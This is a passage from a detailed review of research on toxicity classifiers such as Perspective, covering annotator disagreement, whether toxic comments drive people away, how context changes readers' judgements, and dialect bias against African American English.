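Beliefs had weaker effects on the other posts. People with traditional values found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, but conservatives were slightly more likely to rate it as racist. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The main links between beliefs and ratings were weaker but in the same direction.

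Sap and colleagues also asked whose opinions Perspective's scores resemble. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are low, the difference between them just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot study.

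If annotators' beliefs affect their labels more than their identity does, then recruiting by race or sexual orientation is an indirect way to change the labels. Recruiting by belief would be more effective but harder to defend, because a site that hired only people who think hate speech is harmful would largely be deciding the labels in advance.

### Disagreement or mistake?

Annotators may split on a comment because they react to it differently, or because some of them were tired, misread it or clicked the wrong button. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these cases apart in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*. They had data science students, mostly from Eastern Europe, re-annotate 1,983 of the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had released for its competition, with five annotators for most comments. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was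 0.57, somewhat higher than for the original toxicity labels.

Pachinger and colleagues then examined 60 comments that three students had called toxic and two had not. They thought reasonable people could differ on 46 of them, including one that told an editor his edits "are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous", which insults the edits more than the editor. In 11 others, the answer was clear and some of the students had got it wrong. Seven of those were definitely insults or incitement, and four were definitely harmless. Even among the closest votes, reasonable disagreement was about four times as common as error.

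Pachinger and colleagues also found errors in Jigsaw's labels. By combined vote, the students classed 155 comments labelled toxic in Jigsaw's data as neither toxic nor vulgar. The researchers reviewed 50 of these and judged 14 plainly harmless, 12 borderline, and 8 toxic only by a broader definition than their own. Most of the rest involved vulgarity, slang or missing context.

To call an answer wrong, though, they needed a standard that didn't depend on the annotators' reactions. They required an insult to have the "recognisable goal" of disparaging someone or something, which is close to a test of intention. Jigsaw's first question, about what would make the annotator leave, has no such standard. Researchers could at most put the same comment to the same person a month later and see whether the answer changes.

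### Recording opinions or enforcing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone who collects labels should decide in advance how they will interpret disagreement between annotators. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own opinions and disagreement is part of the result, as in a survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, they all apply one written rule, and disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that it is unclear.

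They demonstrated the difference with 60 crowdworkers in three groups of 20, who all judged the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt that each tweet was hateful, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third was told to apply criteria for hate speech but got only a one-sentence definition, and its agreement was 0.15, no better than the first group's. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of these tweets, so the two low figures are lower than they would be for a random sample.

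The third group's result counts against Jigsaw's definition, which is also a single sentence. People fill the gaps in a short definition with their own opinions, even if it looks like a rule. The result is consistent with what happened when Vidgen and colleagues gave Jigsaw's sentence to five trained annotators, who disagreed widely.

Jigsaw also mixed the two paradigms by asking annotators for their personal reactions but screening them for correct answers. Röttger and colleagues warn that mixing them produces data that neither represents people's beliefs properly nor reflects one belief consistently.

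Both paradigms take a lot of work. In a descriptive project, researchers must decide whose beliefs to represent and may need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per comment. Collecting all those opinions makes little sense if they are then reduced to one label. A prescriptive project needs guidelines for almost every case (Facebook's ran to 300 pages) and annotators with the time to learn them. Whoever chooses which belief the guidelines express may also overlook minorities, just as a majority vote does. But written guidelines are at least public, so people can read them and object. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) also has annotators record which guideline they applied to each comment, information that most projects lose.

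A definition based on effect fits the descriptive paradigm more naturally. A rule that strangers can apply consistently has to mention things they can see in a comment, such as slurs or questions about somebody's origins, so it is about targets and kinds of language. A site could combine the two approaches by asking its Asian readers which comments make them want to leave, then writing rules against those comments. Annotators would no longer have to guess how those readers react.

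### Personal thresholds

A simpler remedy is to keep one classifier and let each reader set the threshold. Kumar and colleagues tested how well this would predict whether participants wanted to see a comment. Perspective was right 37 percent of the time with the best single threshold for everybody, and 68 percent of the time on average with the best threshold for each participant, a relative improvement they put at 86 percent.

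The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the single threshold performed so badly. It hid most of the comments, and only 35 percent of those were comments participants didn't want to see. Hiding nothing would have been right about 60 percent of the time. Kumar and colleagues had chosen the threshold to maximise the F1 score, which excludes comments correctly left visible. They also don't describe a test on new comments. If they chose each person's threshold to fit about 20 ratings and then measured accuracy on the same ratings, some of that accuracy is due to chance.

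Setting thresholds by group helped much less. Thresholds by age improved accuracy the most, by 21 percent, while thresholds by political views or LGBTQ status didn't improve it. This is consistent with the high odds ratio for LGBTQ participants, because a group can be more sensitive on average even if its members differ greatly from one another.

Nor can a personal threshold separate "Where are you really from?" from "Damn, that's a lovely bike" if both score 0.2.

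### Juries

A model that predicts each annotator's ratings could distinguish the two comments. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained one on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. It works like a film recommendation system, which predicts your rating of a film from your past ratings and those of similar people. The model uses a comment's text, the annotator's identity in the dataset and the groups the annotator belongs to, and predicts how that annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet.

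The person running the system then describes a jury, for example twelve people, of whom six are women and four are Black. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median jury's verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. A site could use different juries for different subjects, such as one with more women for comments about women's rights.

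On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment. A version that used the annotators' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from using information about individuals. This agrees with the weak results for group thresholds. The gain was especially large for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

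Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would supply by default, and they changed the outcome for 14 percent of comments. The choice of jurors therefore matters in practice, but these results don't show that the new verdicts suit a site's readers better.

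The remedy has several drawbacks. A site must collect sensitive information about annotators, and it can choose jurors only by the traits it has recorded. A gardening forum could seat six conservatives, for example, but not six gardeners if the annotators' hobbies were not recorded. The moderators gave non-binary people 31.5 times their usual share of seats, but only about 1 percent of survey participants, roughly 170 people, were non-binary, so their opinions would have to represent those of non-binary readers everywhere. The jurors also need not have visited the site.

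With a jury, someone also has to choose which readers count. Suppose the model perfectly predicts how the ten annotators from the earlier example would react to "Where are you really from?" A twelve-person jury will then call the comment toxic by majority if seven of its members are from Asian families, but harmless if only five are. Under Jigsaw's procedure, someone also made this choice by hiring whoever was available, but it was much harder to see.

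Pachinger and colleagues tried a simpler way to protect minority opinions, which needs no information about the annotators. With five votes, they labelled a comment toxic if at least three people called it toxic, labelled it harmless if at most one did, and discarded it if exactly two did. RoBERTa, a language model, reached an F1 score of 0.90 when trained on these labels, so classifiers can learn from them. But the rule removes many of the hardest cases from the test data as well as the training data, and it does little to protect a small group. If a fifth of all annotators would leave a discussion because of a comment, the rule would label the comment harmless for 74 percent of random five-person panels, label it toxic for only 6 percent, and discard it for the other 20 percent.

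## Whether toxic comments make people leave

Sites ask annotators to predict whether a comment will make readers leave a discussion. Researchers can check these predictions because websites record when people write, click and come back. Ideally, they would show a comment to randomly chosen readers, hide it from the rest and count how many in each group left. The published studies approximate this experiment in different ways, and their results seem to conflict.

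### Wikipedia editors under attack

The simplest way to find out whether toxic comments make people leave is to ask them. Wulczyn and colleagues report that in the Wikimedia Foundation's 2015 survey, 54 percent of the editors who had experienced harassment said they took part less in the project where it happened. The survey ran for two weeks in 16 languages and got 3,845 responses, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate existing research on in-product communication and/or survey*. About 1,460 respondents were sure that someone had harassed them, so the 54 percent is roughly 790 editors.

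Half of the respondents had seen others harassed. Of these witnesses, 20 percent said they had stopped contributing for a while in response, 5 percent had stopped altogether, and 17 percent had considered stopping.

The survey probably attracted people with bad experiences, but it missed most of those who had left for good, since they were unlikely to see it. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Harassment also covers much more than rude comments. In the discussion below The Signpost's *Harassment survey 2015; Luis Villa to leave WMF; knowledge engine background* (2016), one reader calculated that the foundation's figures implied 891 victims of revenge porn. Another argued that the foundation had counted people who entered "0" for a form of harassment as having experienced it. That mistake would affect the breakdown by form but not the 54 percent.

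*Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) used editing records instead of people's memories. The researchers collected 57 million comments in six languages from users' discussion pages, or talk pages. Each page belongs to one editor, so they knew whom a comment addressed. They counted a comment as toxic if any of six Perspective scores was at least 0.8.

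For each recipient, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before and after the comment. Because editors' activity can fall for other reasons, they made the same count for similarly active editors who had received only nontoxic comments. The loss associated with a toxic comment is

Δ = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the recipients' average active days before and after the toxic comments, and C₁ and C₂ are the same averages for the comparison group. If the recipients' average fell from 20 days to 17, and the comparison group's from 20 to 18.2, Δ would be −3 − (−1.8) = −1.2.

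On English Wikipedia, editors lost an average of 1.2 active days after a toxic comment. The losses in the other languages ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French, and all were statistically significant. An average of 1.2 days could reflect large losses for a few editors, such as 60 days for one in fifty and none for the rest.

Wikipedia editors were more likely to stop editing completely after a toxic comment, at every stage from their first edit to their hundredth. Newcomers who received one after their first or second edit were about 56 percent as likely to continue as other newcomers. Many newcomers leave anyway, and 47 percent of English Wikipedia's editors never make a second edit.

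The study shows an association. The preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but the published title says "are associated with". Smirnov and colleagues point out that a wider conflict could produce both the toxic comment and the drop in activity. Suppose two editors keep undoing each other's changes to an article. The loser is insulted on his talk page and gives up, but he might have given up without the insult. Editors in the comparison group match him in activity but may not have been in any quarrel.

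Losses were larger for comments with higher scores. The comments may have caused these losses, but worse quarrels also tend to produce ruder comments and could have caused the losses themselves. Smirnov and colleagues multiplied the loss per editor by the number of recipients to get a total of 265 human-years for English Wikipedia. This total measures the effect of toxicity only if the comments caused the whole loss.

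### Hiding toxic posts from readers

An experiment can separate the effect of toxic comments from the effect of the quarrels in which they appear. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it hid posts, comments and replies that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, from 391 participants chosen at random. It usually hid them in under half a second, and participants didn't know that the study was about toxicity. The extension hid about 7 percent of the content these 391 participants would otherwise have been shown.

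These people were mostly onlookers, since little of what people see on social media is addressed to them. If toxic content drove them away, they should have stayed longer once it was gone. The table shows the results relative to the average.

| Outcome per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | No clear change | −7% |
| Posts and comments loaded | −23% | No clear change | No clear change |
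| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Reactions and posts | −10% (weak evidence) | No clear change | +36% (weak evidence) |

The second row includes the hidden items, so the extension couldn't lower the count just by hiding things.

The last row matters most for Jigsaw's goal of keeping people in the conversation, but its evidence is the weakest. Twitter's own data, available for only some days, also show that treated users posted about 0.9 fewer tweets a day from their phones, where the extension hid nothing. The average was 2.8 a day. There is therefore little sign that hiding toxicity encouraged people to speak.

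The participants spent 1.9 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and YouTube but 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so their total time online barely changed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think toxic posts make people curious. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. But people may keep reading things they would rather not have seen. There was some evidence that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They did find a profane post more entertaining than a similar clean one. A site that judged comments only by how long people stayed would therefore miss some of the harm. However, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that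 filtering out toxic content made participants' mental health slightly worse, possibly because they felt lonelier.

The main experiment shows that hiding toxic content caused engagement to drop, but it shows this only for its participants. They were heavy users who were still on social media in 2022, so the sample excluded anyone whom abuse had already driven off. The drop was larger among those who had seen more toxic content beforehand, perhaps because they tolerated or even liked it. The extension also hid the visible replies to a toxic post, so participants lost some harmless conversation too. With a more cautious method of calculating uncertainty, the overall drop in engagement was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the drop on Facebook was.

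In two larger experiments, filtering offensive content neither increased participation, as Jigsaw's definition suggests it would, nor reduced it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports on these trials, which involved 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The 2022 trial tested a filter that hid comments after users had reported them. The trial in 2023 and 2024 tested one that used a classifier to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them.

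The filter based on reports was a weak test, because someone had to read a comment before reporting it, and that person may well have been its target. The classifier didn't have this problem. But Nextdoor's members use their real names and live near one another, so they may have reasons to stay that strangers on Twitter don't have.

An even larger experiment is weaker evidence about toxicity. In a study of 8 million users, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed of a TikTok-like platform in India with random posts. Users shown the random posts saw 27 percent less toxic content and used the platform 35 percent less. However, they also lost the videos that the algorithm had picked for them, which could easily explain why they used it less.

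### Toxic threads that keep growing

Other researchers have looked at whole discussions. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms, from Usenet discussion groups in 1989 to Twitter in 2023. They divided long threads into about twenty equal stretches. For each stretch, they calculated the share of comments with a Perspective score above 0.6, and a measure of participation:

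participation = number of different commenters / number of comments

Ten comments by ten people give 1, and ten comments by two people having an argument give 0.2.

Avalle and colleagues found that participation fell as threads went on, but toxicity stayed about the same. Participation also fell in much the same way in unusually toxic threads as in others. They conclude that people may leave discussions regardless of toxicity, which challenges the assumption in Perspective's definition that toxic comments are likely to make people leave.

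Their measure doesn't track individuals, though. Suppose ten people have each written one comment about the cycle lane when somebody calls Martin an idiot. Martin and two bystanders leave, and three strangers join because of the fight. The next ten comments again come from ten people, so participation stays at 1 even though the insult made three people leave.

Avalle and colleagues found strong correlations between the participation trends of toxic and nontoxic threads, but this evidence is also weaker than it looks, because correlation doesn't measure how fast participation falls. A trend of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 correlates perfectly with one of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, even though participation falls twice as fast in the second. The paper's direct comparison of the slopes is more convincing, and it found no significant difference in most of the datasets.

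Studying only long threads would miss those that a toxic comment cut short, so Avalle and colleagues also looked at threads of 6 to 20 comments and compared the first three comments with the last three. If toxic comments ended discussions, the last three should have been more toxic, but they weren't. This is good evidence that toxic comments don't usually end discussions, though they may still drive out individual participants. Avalle and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity might also keep silent readers from joining in, which their data can't show.

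For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) collected 1.18 million conversations involving five American news outlets and candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. They mapped each conversation as a tree, with the first tweet at the root and each reply branching from the tweet it answered. Larger, wider and deeper trees contained a higher share of toxic tweets, which looks even worse for Jigsaw's definition.

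Saveski and colleagues didn't measure whether people left. A reply tree of 500 tweets could come from 20 people who kept posting, or from 500 who each wrote once and left. In the news data, 45 percent of users posted only one tweet during the year. The researchers also excluded tweets that got no replies, so the data omit any tweet so toxic that nobody answered it.

The size of a conversation may also affect its toxicity. A popular tweet attracts strangers, who are ruder. In the news data, users with no follower connection to the author of a toxic tweet gave a toxic reply about 30 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 24 percent for connected users. A divisive subject could also make a conversation both longer and angrier.

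Among reply trees of similar size, those with more back-and-forth tended to be less toxic. Many of the big toxic trees may therefore have been crowds of people replying angrily to one tweet, which isn't the kind of participation Jigsaw wanted to protect.

### The circularity in choosing toxic comments by score

Smirnov and colleagues used Perspective to find toxic comments and then asked whether those comments drove people away. But Perspective was trained on ratings from annotators who judged, among other things, whether comments would make people leave. If Jigsaw's definition is taken literally, the answer follows from it, because a comment that is unlikely to make anybody leave isn't toxic.

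Smirnov and colleagues checked whether the departures annotators imagined, as reproduced by a classifier, matched real ones. The result could have gone either way, because the classifier was given only the comments' text, not the editing records. The test is no more circular than checking a rain forecast against the weather. The imagined departures did match real ones to some extent, which counts in the score's favour.

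The circularity distorts the comparison group more. "Perhaps your family would feel more at home in another country" is polite enough that it may well score low, so a study like this would count it as nontoxic. If the recipient then left Wikipedia, the study would treat her departure as part of the normal drop in activity. It would therefore underestimate how many people hurtful comments drive away, and it could not show that polite comments also drive people away.

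It also makes the definition hard to refute. When Avalle and colleagues find that comments scoring above 0.6 don't reduce participation, a defender can reply that the classifier mislabeled those comments as toxic. This reply has some merit, since annotators following Jigsaw's later instructions could call a comment toxic for rudeness alone. But if defenders blame the classifier for every failed prediction, no study that uses it can count against the definition.

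Checking Perspective's scores against more annotators doesn't show whether toxic comments make people leave. Saveski and colleagues had three people label each of 3,000 tweets, and Perspective separated toxic tweets from harmless ones fairly well (an AUC of 0.86). But those annotators used Perspective's own definition, so they too were guessing whether a tweet would make people leave.

Avalle and colleagues' check with two other classifiers is more useful. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so it has the same problem. IMSYPP, from a European project on hate speech, uses a different definition but gave similar results.

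The circularity makes the result of the field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues more striking. Readers stayed for less time when posts with high Detoxify scores were hidden, even though Detoxify's training labels came from people who had been thinking about what would make them leave.

A cleaner test would select comments by a criterion that doesn't mention readers' reactions, such as whether the comment insults somebody, and then count how many people leave. The personal attack labels in *Ex Machina* would be a good place to start.

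### Repelling the target, holding the onlookers

Perhaps a toxic comment drives away the person it is aimed at but keeps everyone else around. Hartmann and colleagues similarly conclude from the research that the same content can put off some readers and engage others, depending on their relationship to it. This would explain why Wikipedia editors became less active after toxic messages on their own pages, while Facebook users spent less time on the site once other people's toxic posts disappeared.

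The results may plausibly differ because some readers were targets and others onlookers, but the studies also differ in many other ways. One counted days spent editing an encyclopedia, which is unpaid work, while the other mainly counted minutes and clicks from people scrolling through Facebook, which is mostly entertainment. Some bystanders also leave, according to witnesses in the Wikimedia survey, and Nextdoor's filters made no difference either way. A proper test would follow both the target and the onlookers of the same comment, and none of these studies did.

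If the explanation is right, a single score for leaving can't work well. Suppose "You're an idiot, Martin" raises Martin's chance of leaving by 50 percentage points and lowers each onlooker's by 1 point. With 99 onlookers, the expected change in the number of people who leave is

0.50 − 99 × 0.01 = −0.49

The insult keeps about half a person more in the discussion than it drives out. With only 19 onlookers, the same insult causes a net loss of about a third of a person (+0.31 departures). A score based only on the text would be the same in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

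Adding up departures is also the wrong calculation for a site that wants to protect voices in conversation, because Martin was taking part, while an onlooker who stays to watch him being insulted may never write a comment. Jigsaw's wording, which refers to "someone", doesn't require this calculation, since it is enough that Martin would probably leave. But the annotators who produced the labels were strangers reading insults meant for other people, so their position was closest to that of the onlookers, the group for whom the evidence of leaving is weakest.

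A site could instead use two scores, one for the chance that a comment drives out the person it addresses and one for its effect on everybody else. Perspective couldn't calculate them from the text alone, because "you" in a comment could refer to anyone. But the site's own comment system usually records who each reply is addressed to and whether that person came back.

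## Whether context and knowledge of the author change readers' judgements

Jigsaw's annotators judged each comment by itself, but people reading a comment on a site can usually see what it replies to, and some know who wrote it. They can use this to work out what the writer meant. If their reaction depends on what they think the writer meant, a label based on the comment's effect also depends on that guess.

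Take "haha you guys are a bunch of losers" again. Let h be how likely a reader thinks it is that the writer was being contemptuous and not joking. Let a be the chance that she calls the comment toxic if she takes it as contempt, and b the chance if she takes it as a joke. The overall chance that she calls it toxic is

h × a + (1 − h) × b

Suppose a is 0.95 and b is 0.2. A stranger who sees only the words might put h at 0.8, which gives 0.80. Someone in a chess club whose members have teased each other for years might put h at 0.05, which gives 0.24. The two readers have the same reactions to contempt and to jokes, so the whole difference comes from their guesses about the author.

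If a and b are equal, the guess doesn't matter. The grieving sister in the cycle lane discussion, for example, might have left even if she had known the writer meant well.

Researchers can test how much readers rely on such guesses by changing what annotators know about a comment while leaving its words alone.

### Showing annotators the previous comment

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two separate groups of crowdworkers judge the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Three people from each group judged each comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the title of the discussion and the comment before it. In early trials, workers tended to ignore the context when they saw more than one earlier comment, so the team showed only one and made people read it by asking whether it was more or less toxic than the reply.

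The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. With context, nine changed to toxic and four to harmless. One of the four read, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Its author was asking how people might misinterpret a flame on top of a gay pride emblem, a worry the previous commenter had raised. Without that earlier comment, the question looks like a homophobic taunt.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in toxicity, but only 13 labels changed, split nine to four, which is too few to establish a direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 27 percent of the time. With only three people on a panel, some labels would also have changed even if both groups had seen the same thing. A larger set gives better evidence of an increase. Annotators called 0.6 percent of 10,000 comments toxic when shown no context,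 and 1.5 percent of 10,000 other comments toxic when shown context.

Classifiers gained little from context. Perspective's AUC rose from 79.3 to 81.9 percent when the team added the previous comment to the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Classifiers that the team trained to use context didn't improve consistently either. But only about 30 of the roughly 2,000 comments in each test were toxic, so the team could easily have missed a useful gain.

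In a follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), five new annotators judged each of 10,000 Civil Comments posts together with the post it answered. Compared with the original annotators, who had seen no context, the share calling a post toxic fell for 24.3 percent of posts and rose for 9.6 percent. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the 2020 study, but that study had found more toxicity with context.

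One of their examples shows how context can change the apparent purpose of a comment. Somebody asked whether "the gas guy" should be able to refuse to pump gas for a gay man. Sixty percent of the annotators who saw only this question called it toxic, presumably because it seemed to defend turning gay customers away. The previous post had argued that making a cake requires the baker to take part, whereas selling gasoline doesn't. As a reply, the question looks more like a challenge to that argument, and no annotator who saw both posts called it toxic.

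Context probably doesn't explain the whole drop in toxicity, though. By Yue's count, the new annotators called 1.2 percent of the posts toxic, compared with 7.2 percent for the original ones. Reading one earlier post seems unlikely to make five sixths of the toxic posts harmless, so the new annotators were probably also harder to offend.

Two other studies found that context mostly makes comments look milder. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), context mainly corrected the labels of harmless comments that had looked toxic, because the surrounding conversation was usually friendly or neutral. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) had people relabel tweets with the preceding text shown. According to Xenos and colleagues, the added text was more likely to make a tweet seem less abusive, even if it contained profanity.

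A study from City, University of London and Imperial College London seems to show the reverse. Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, used 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. A majority of annotators called 28.1 percent of them toxic when they saw only the comment, and 31.1 percent when they also saw the title and image of the post it responded to.

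But the annotators who had context judged the comment, title and image as a whole. Counting individual answers, 33.5 percent were "toxic" without context and 37.9 percent with it. Only 81.2 percent of the toxic answers given with context marked the comment itself as toxic, which is

0.812 × 37.9 ≈ 30.8

percent of all the answers given with context. As far as the published percentages allow a comparison, people found the comments themselves slightly less toxic in context, and the increase came from toxic titles and images.

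Context also affected annotators differently depending on their politics. With context, the share of samples that a majority of left-leaning annotators called toxic rose from 27.4 to 34.8 percent, while the share for right-leaning annotators fell from 10.2 to 4.8 percent. A title and an image can make a comment's meaning clear, but they also give people more to disagree about. In the part of the study that compared men and women, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.36 to 0.20 with context.

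### Why the average effect looks small

Of the 250 Wikipedia comments, the group without context called 11 toxic and the group with context called 16 toxic. Only 7 comments were on both lists, so the groups disagreed about 13 of the 20 comments that at least one of them called toxic. Across all 250, context changed the share of toxic comments by only 2 percentage points and left 95 percent of the labels as they were, but most of those comments were harmless with or without it.

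Context matters for only 13 of the 250 comments, but those 13 are among the 20 that might be toxic, which are the kind moderators spend their time on. A classifier that copied the labels of the group without context would be wrong about all 13, but would still agree with the group that saw context 95 percent of the time. This helps explain why researchers saw so little benefit from giving classifiers context.

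Xenos and colleagues found that Perspective's errors were larger for posts whose scores changed more with context. Adding the previous post to the text reduced the errors on posts whose scores had changed by at least 0.2, but made no visible difference over the whole set.

They also trained a language model to predict, from the post alone, how much context would change people's judgement. By their measure, 39.6 percent of the 250 posts it picked were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2 percent of 250 random posts. A site could use such a model to decide when a moderator should look at the earlier discussion, which would take less work than checking it for every post.

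An average also hides errors that mostly affect a small group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 46 percent of harmless comments in one dialect but only 9 percent of other harmless comments. If 2 percent of a site's harmless comments are in that dialect, the overall false alarm rate is 9.7 percent, so the site would hardly notice the problem. Researchers have measured a gap of about this size for African American English.

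### African American English and toxicity labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "I saw his ass yesterday." In African American English, this means "I saw him yesterday." Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent.

To find out whether this was a general problem, they examined two widely used sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Twitter doesn't record its users' race, so they estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and from census data on race. The model gives the probability that a tweet is in African American English.

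In the first set, of about 25,000 tweets, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the second, of about 100,000, it had a correlation of about 0.35 with the label "abusive". Both correlations remained when Sap and colleagues removed all the tweets containing any given word, so no single word was responsible.

The correlations don't prove that the annotators were biased. The first set came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate speech database. Tweets in African American English that turn up in such a search may really contain more insults than other tweets.

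Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors for the two dialects. They also ran both classifiers on a separate collection of 56 million tweets:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive tweets that the first classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Non-abusive tweets that the second classifier called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
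| Average probability of "offensive" in the separate collection | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive" in the separate collection | 24.6% | 11.4% |

The first two rows probably understate the problem, because they use the crowdworkers' labels as the correct answers. If a crowdworker mislabelled a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier did the same, the classifier's mistake doesn't count as an error. The last two rows show bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues assume.

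The first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3 percent compared with 87.5 percent, even though it flagged harmless tweets in that dialect five times as often. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English.

The dialect model and the classifiers both rely on words, so they may respond to the same ones, which weakens these comparisons. Sap and colleagues therefore also used 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race. The first classifier gave tweets by African Americans an average 20.0 percent probability of being "offensive", compared with 13.5 percent for tweets by white people. This gap is smaller, partly because many African Americans don't write in the dialect, but measuring it doesn't require guessing anyone's dialect.

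Perspective's scores were also higher for African American English. Their correlation with the dialect was 0.31 in the first set of labelled tweets and 0.45 in the second, but only 0.06 in a random sample of the separate collection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

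### Telling annotators who probably wrote it

If annotators misjudge these tweets because they guess wrongly about the writer, telling them about the writer should help. Sap and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets and a different group of workers for each of three versions of the task. One version gave no information about the author, one gave the tweet's likely dialect, and one gave the author's likely race. Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, the share answering "yes" was:

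| Question | No information | Likely dialect | Likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Could be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

The tweets were worded the same each time. When readers knew the author's likely race, they answered "yes" about a third less often to the first question and over a quarter less often to the second, which asked about "anyone". Knowing the dialect clearly reduced "yes" answers only to the second question, and its effect on the first could be due to chance.

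The instructions in both informed versions also explained, though, that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in African American English. Some workers may have been following this rule rather than reacting differently to the comments, and others may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. A cleaner experiment would add only the author's identity. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) does this in a test of language models, by putting "The [ethnicity] person said" in front of an unchanged statement.

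Workers who had no information about the author were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. Jigsaw's change from "you" to "a user" may have had a similar effect on its labels.

Jigsaw's definition doesn't clearly allow the uninformed answers to be called mistakes. If a stranger misunderstands "I saw his ass yesterday" and leaves the discussion, she is wrong about the author, but the comment has still made her leave. To exclude her reaction, the definition would have to refer to readers who understand the dialect, and then annotators who don't understand it couldn't supply the labels.

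### Slurs among friends

How readers judge some words depends heavily on who is speaking. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some members of the groups they insult now use among themselves: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. They chose 100 posts for each word and recruited 21 annotators from those groups, six to nine for each word. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

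This design is cleaner than telling different workers different things, because the same person judges the same words twice. But asking both questions together makes it obvious that the author's identity is supposed to matter.

Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's identity attack score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the supposed author was Black and 0.14 if not, so Perspective's scores were closer to judgements of outsiders. For the f-word, the gap was almost the same for insiders (0.31) and outsiders (0.30). For the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to judgements of insiders (0.18) than of outsiders (0.22).

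The samples are small, and the annotators often disagreed even when they supposed the same author. For posts with the n-word, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17 when they supposed a Black author. Making the same assumption about the author therefore doesn't remove all uncertainty about a comment's effect. The author's identity seemed to matter less when annotators considered a post derogatory, so guesses about the author matter most when the words could be friendly.

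### Language models as judges

Yue tested language models on Civil Comments and found that they use context differently from people, so having a model read the previous comment may not be a good way to take context into account.

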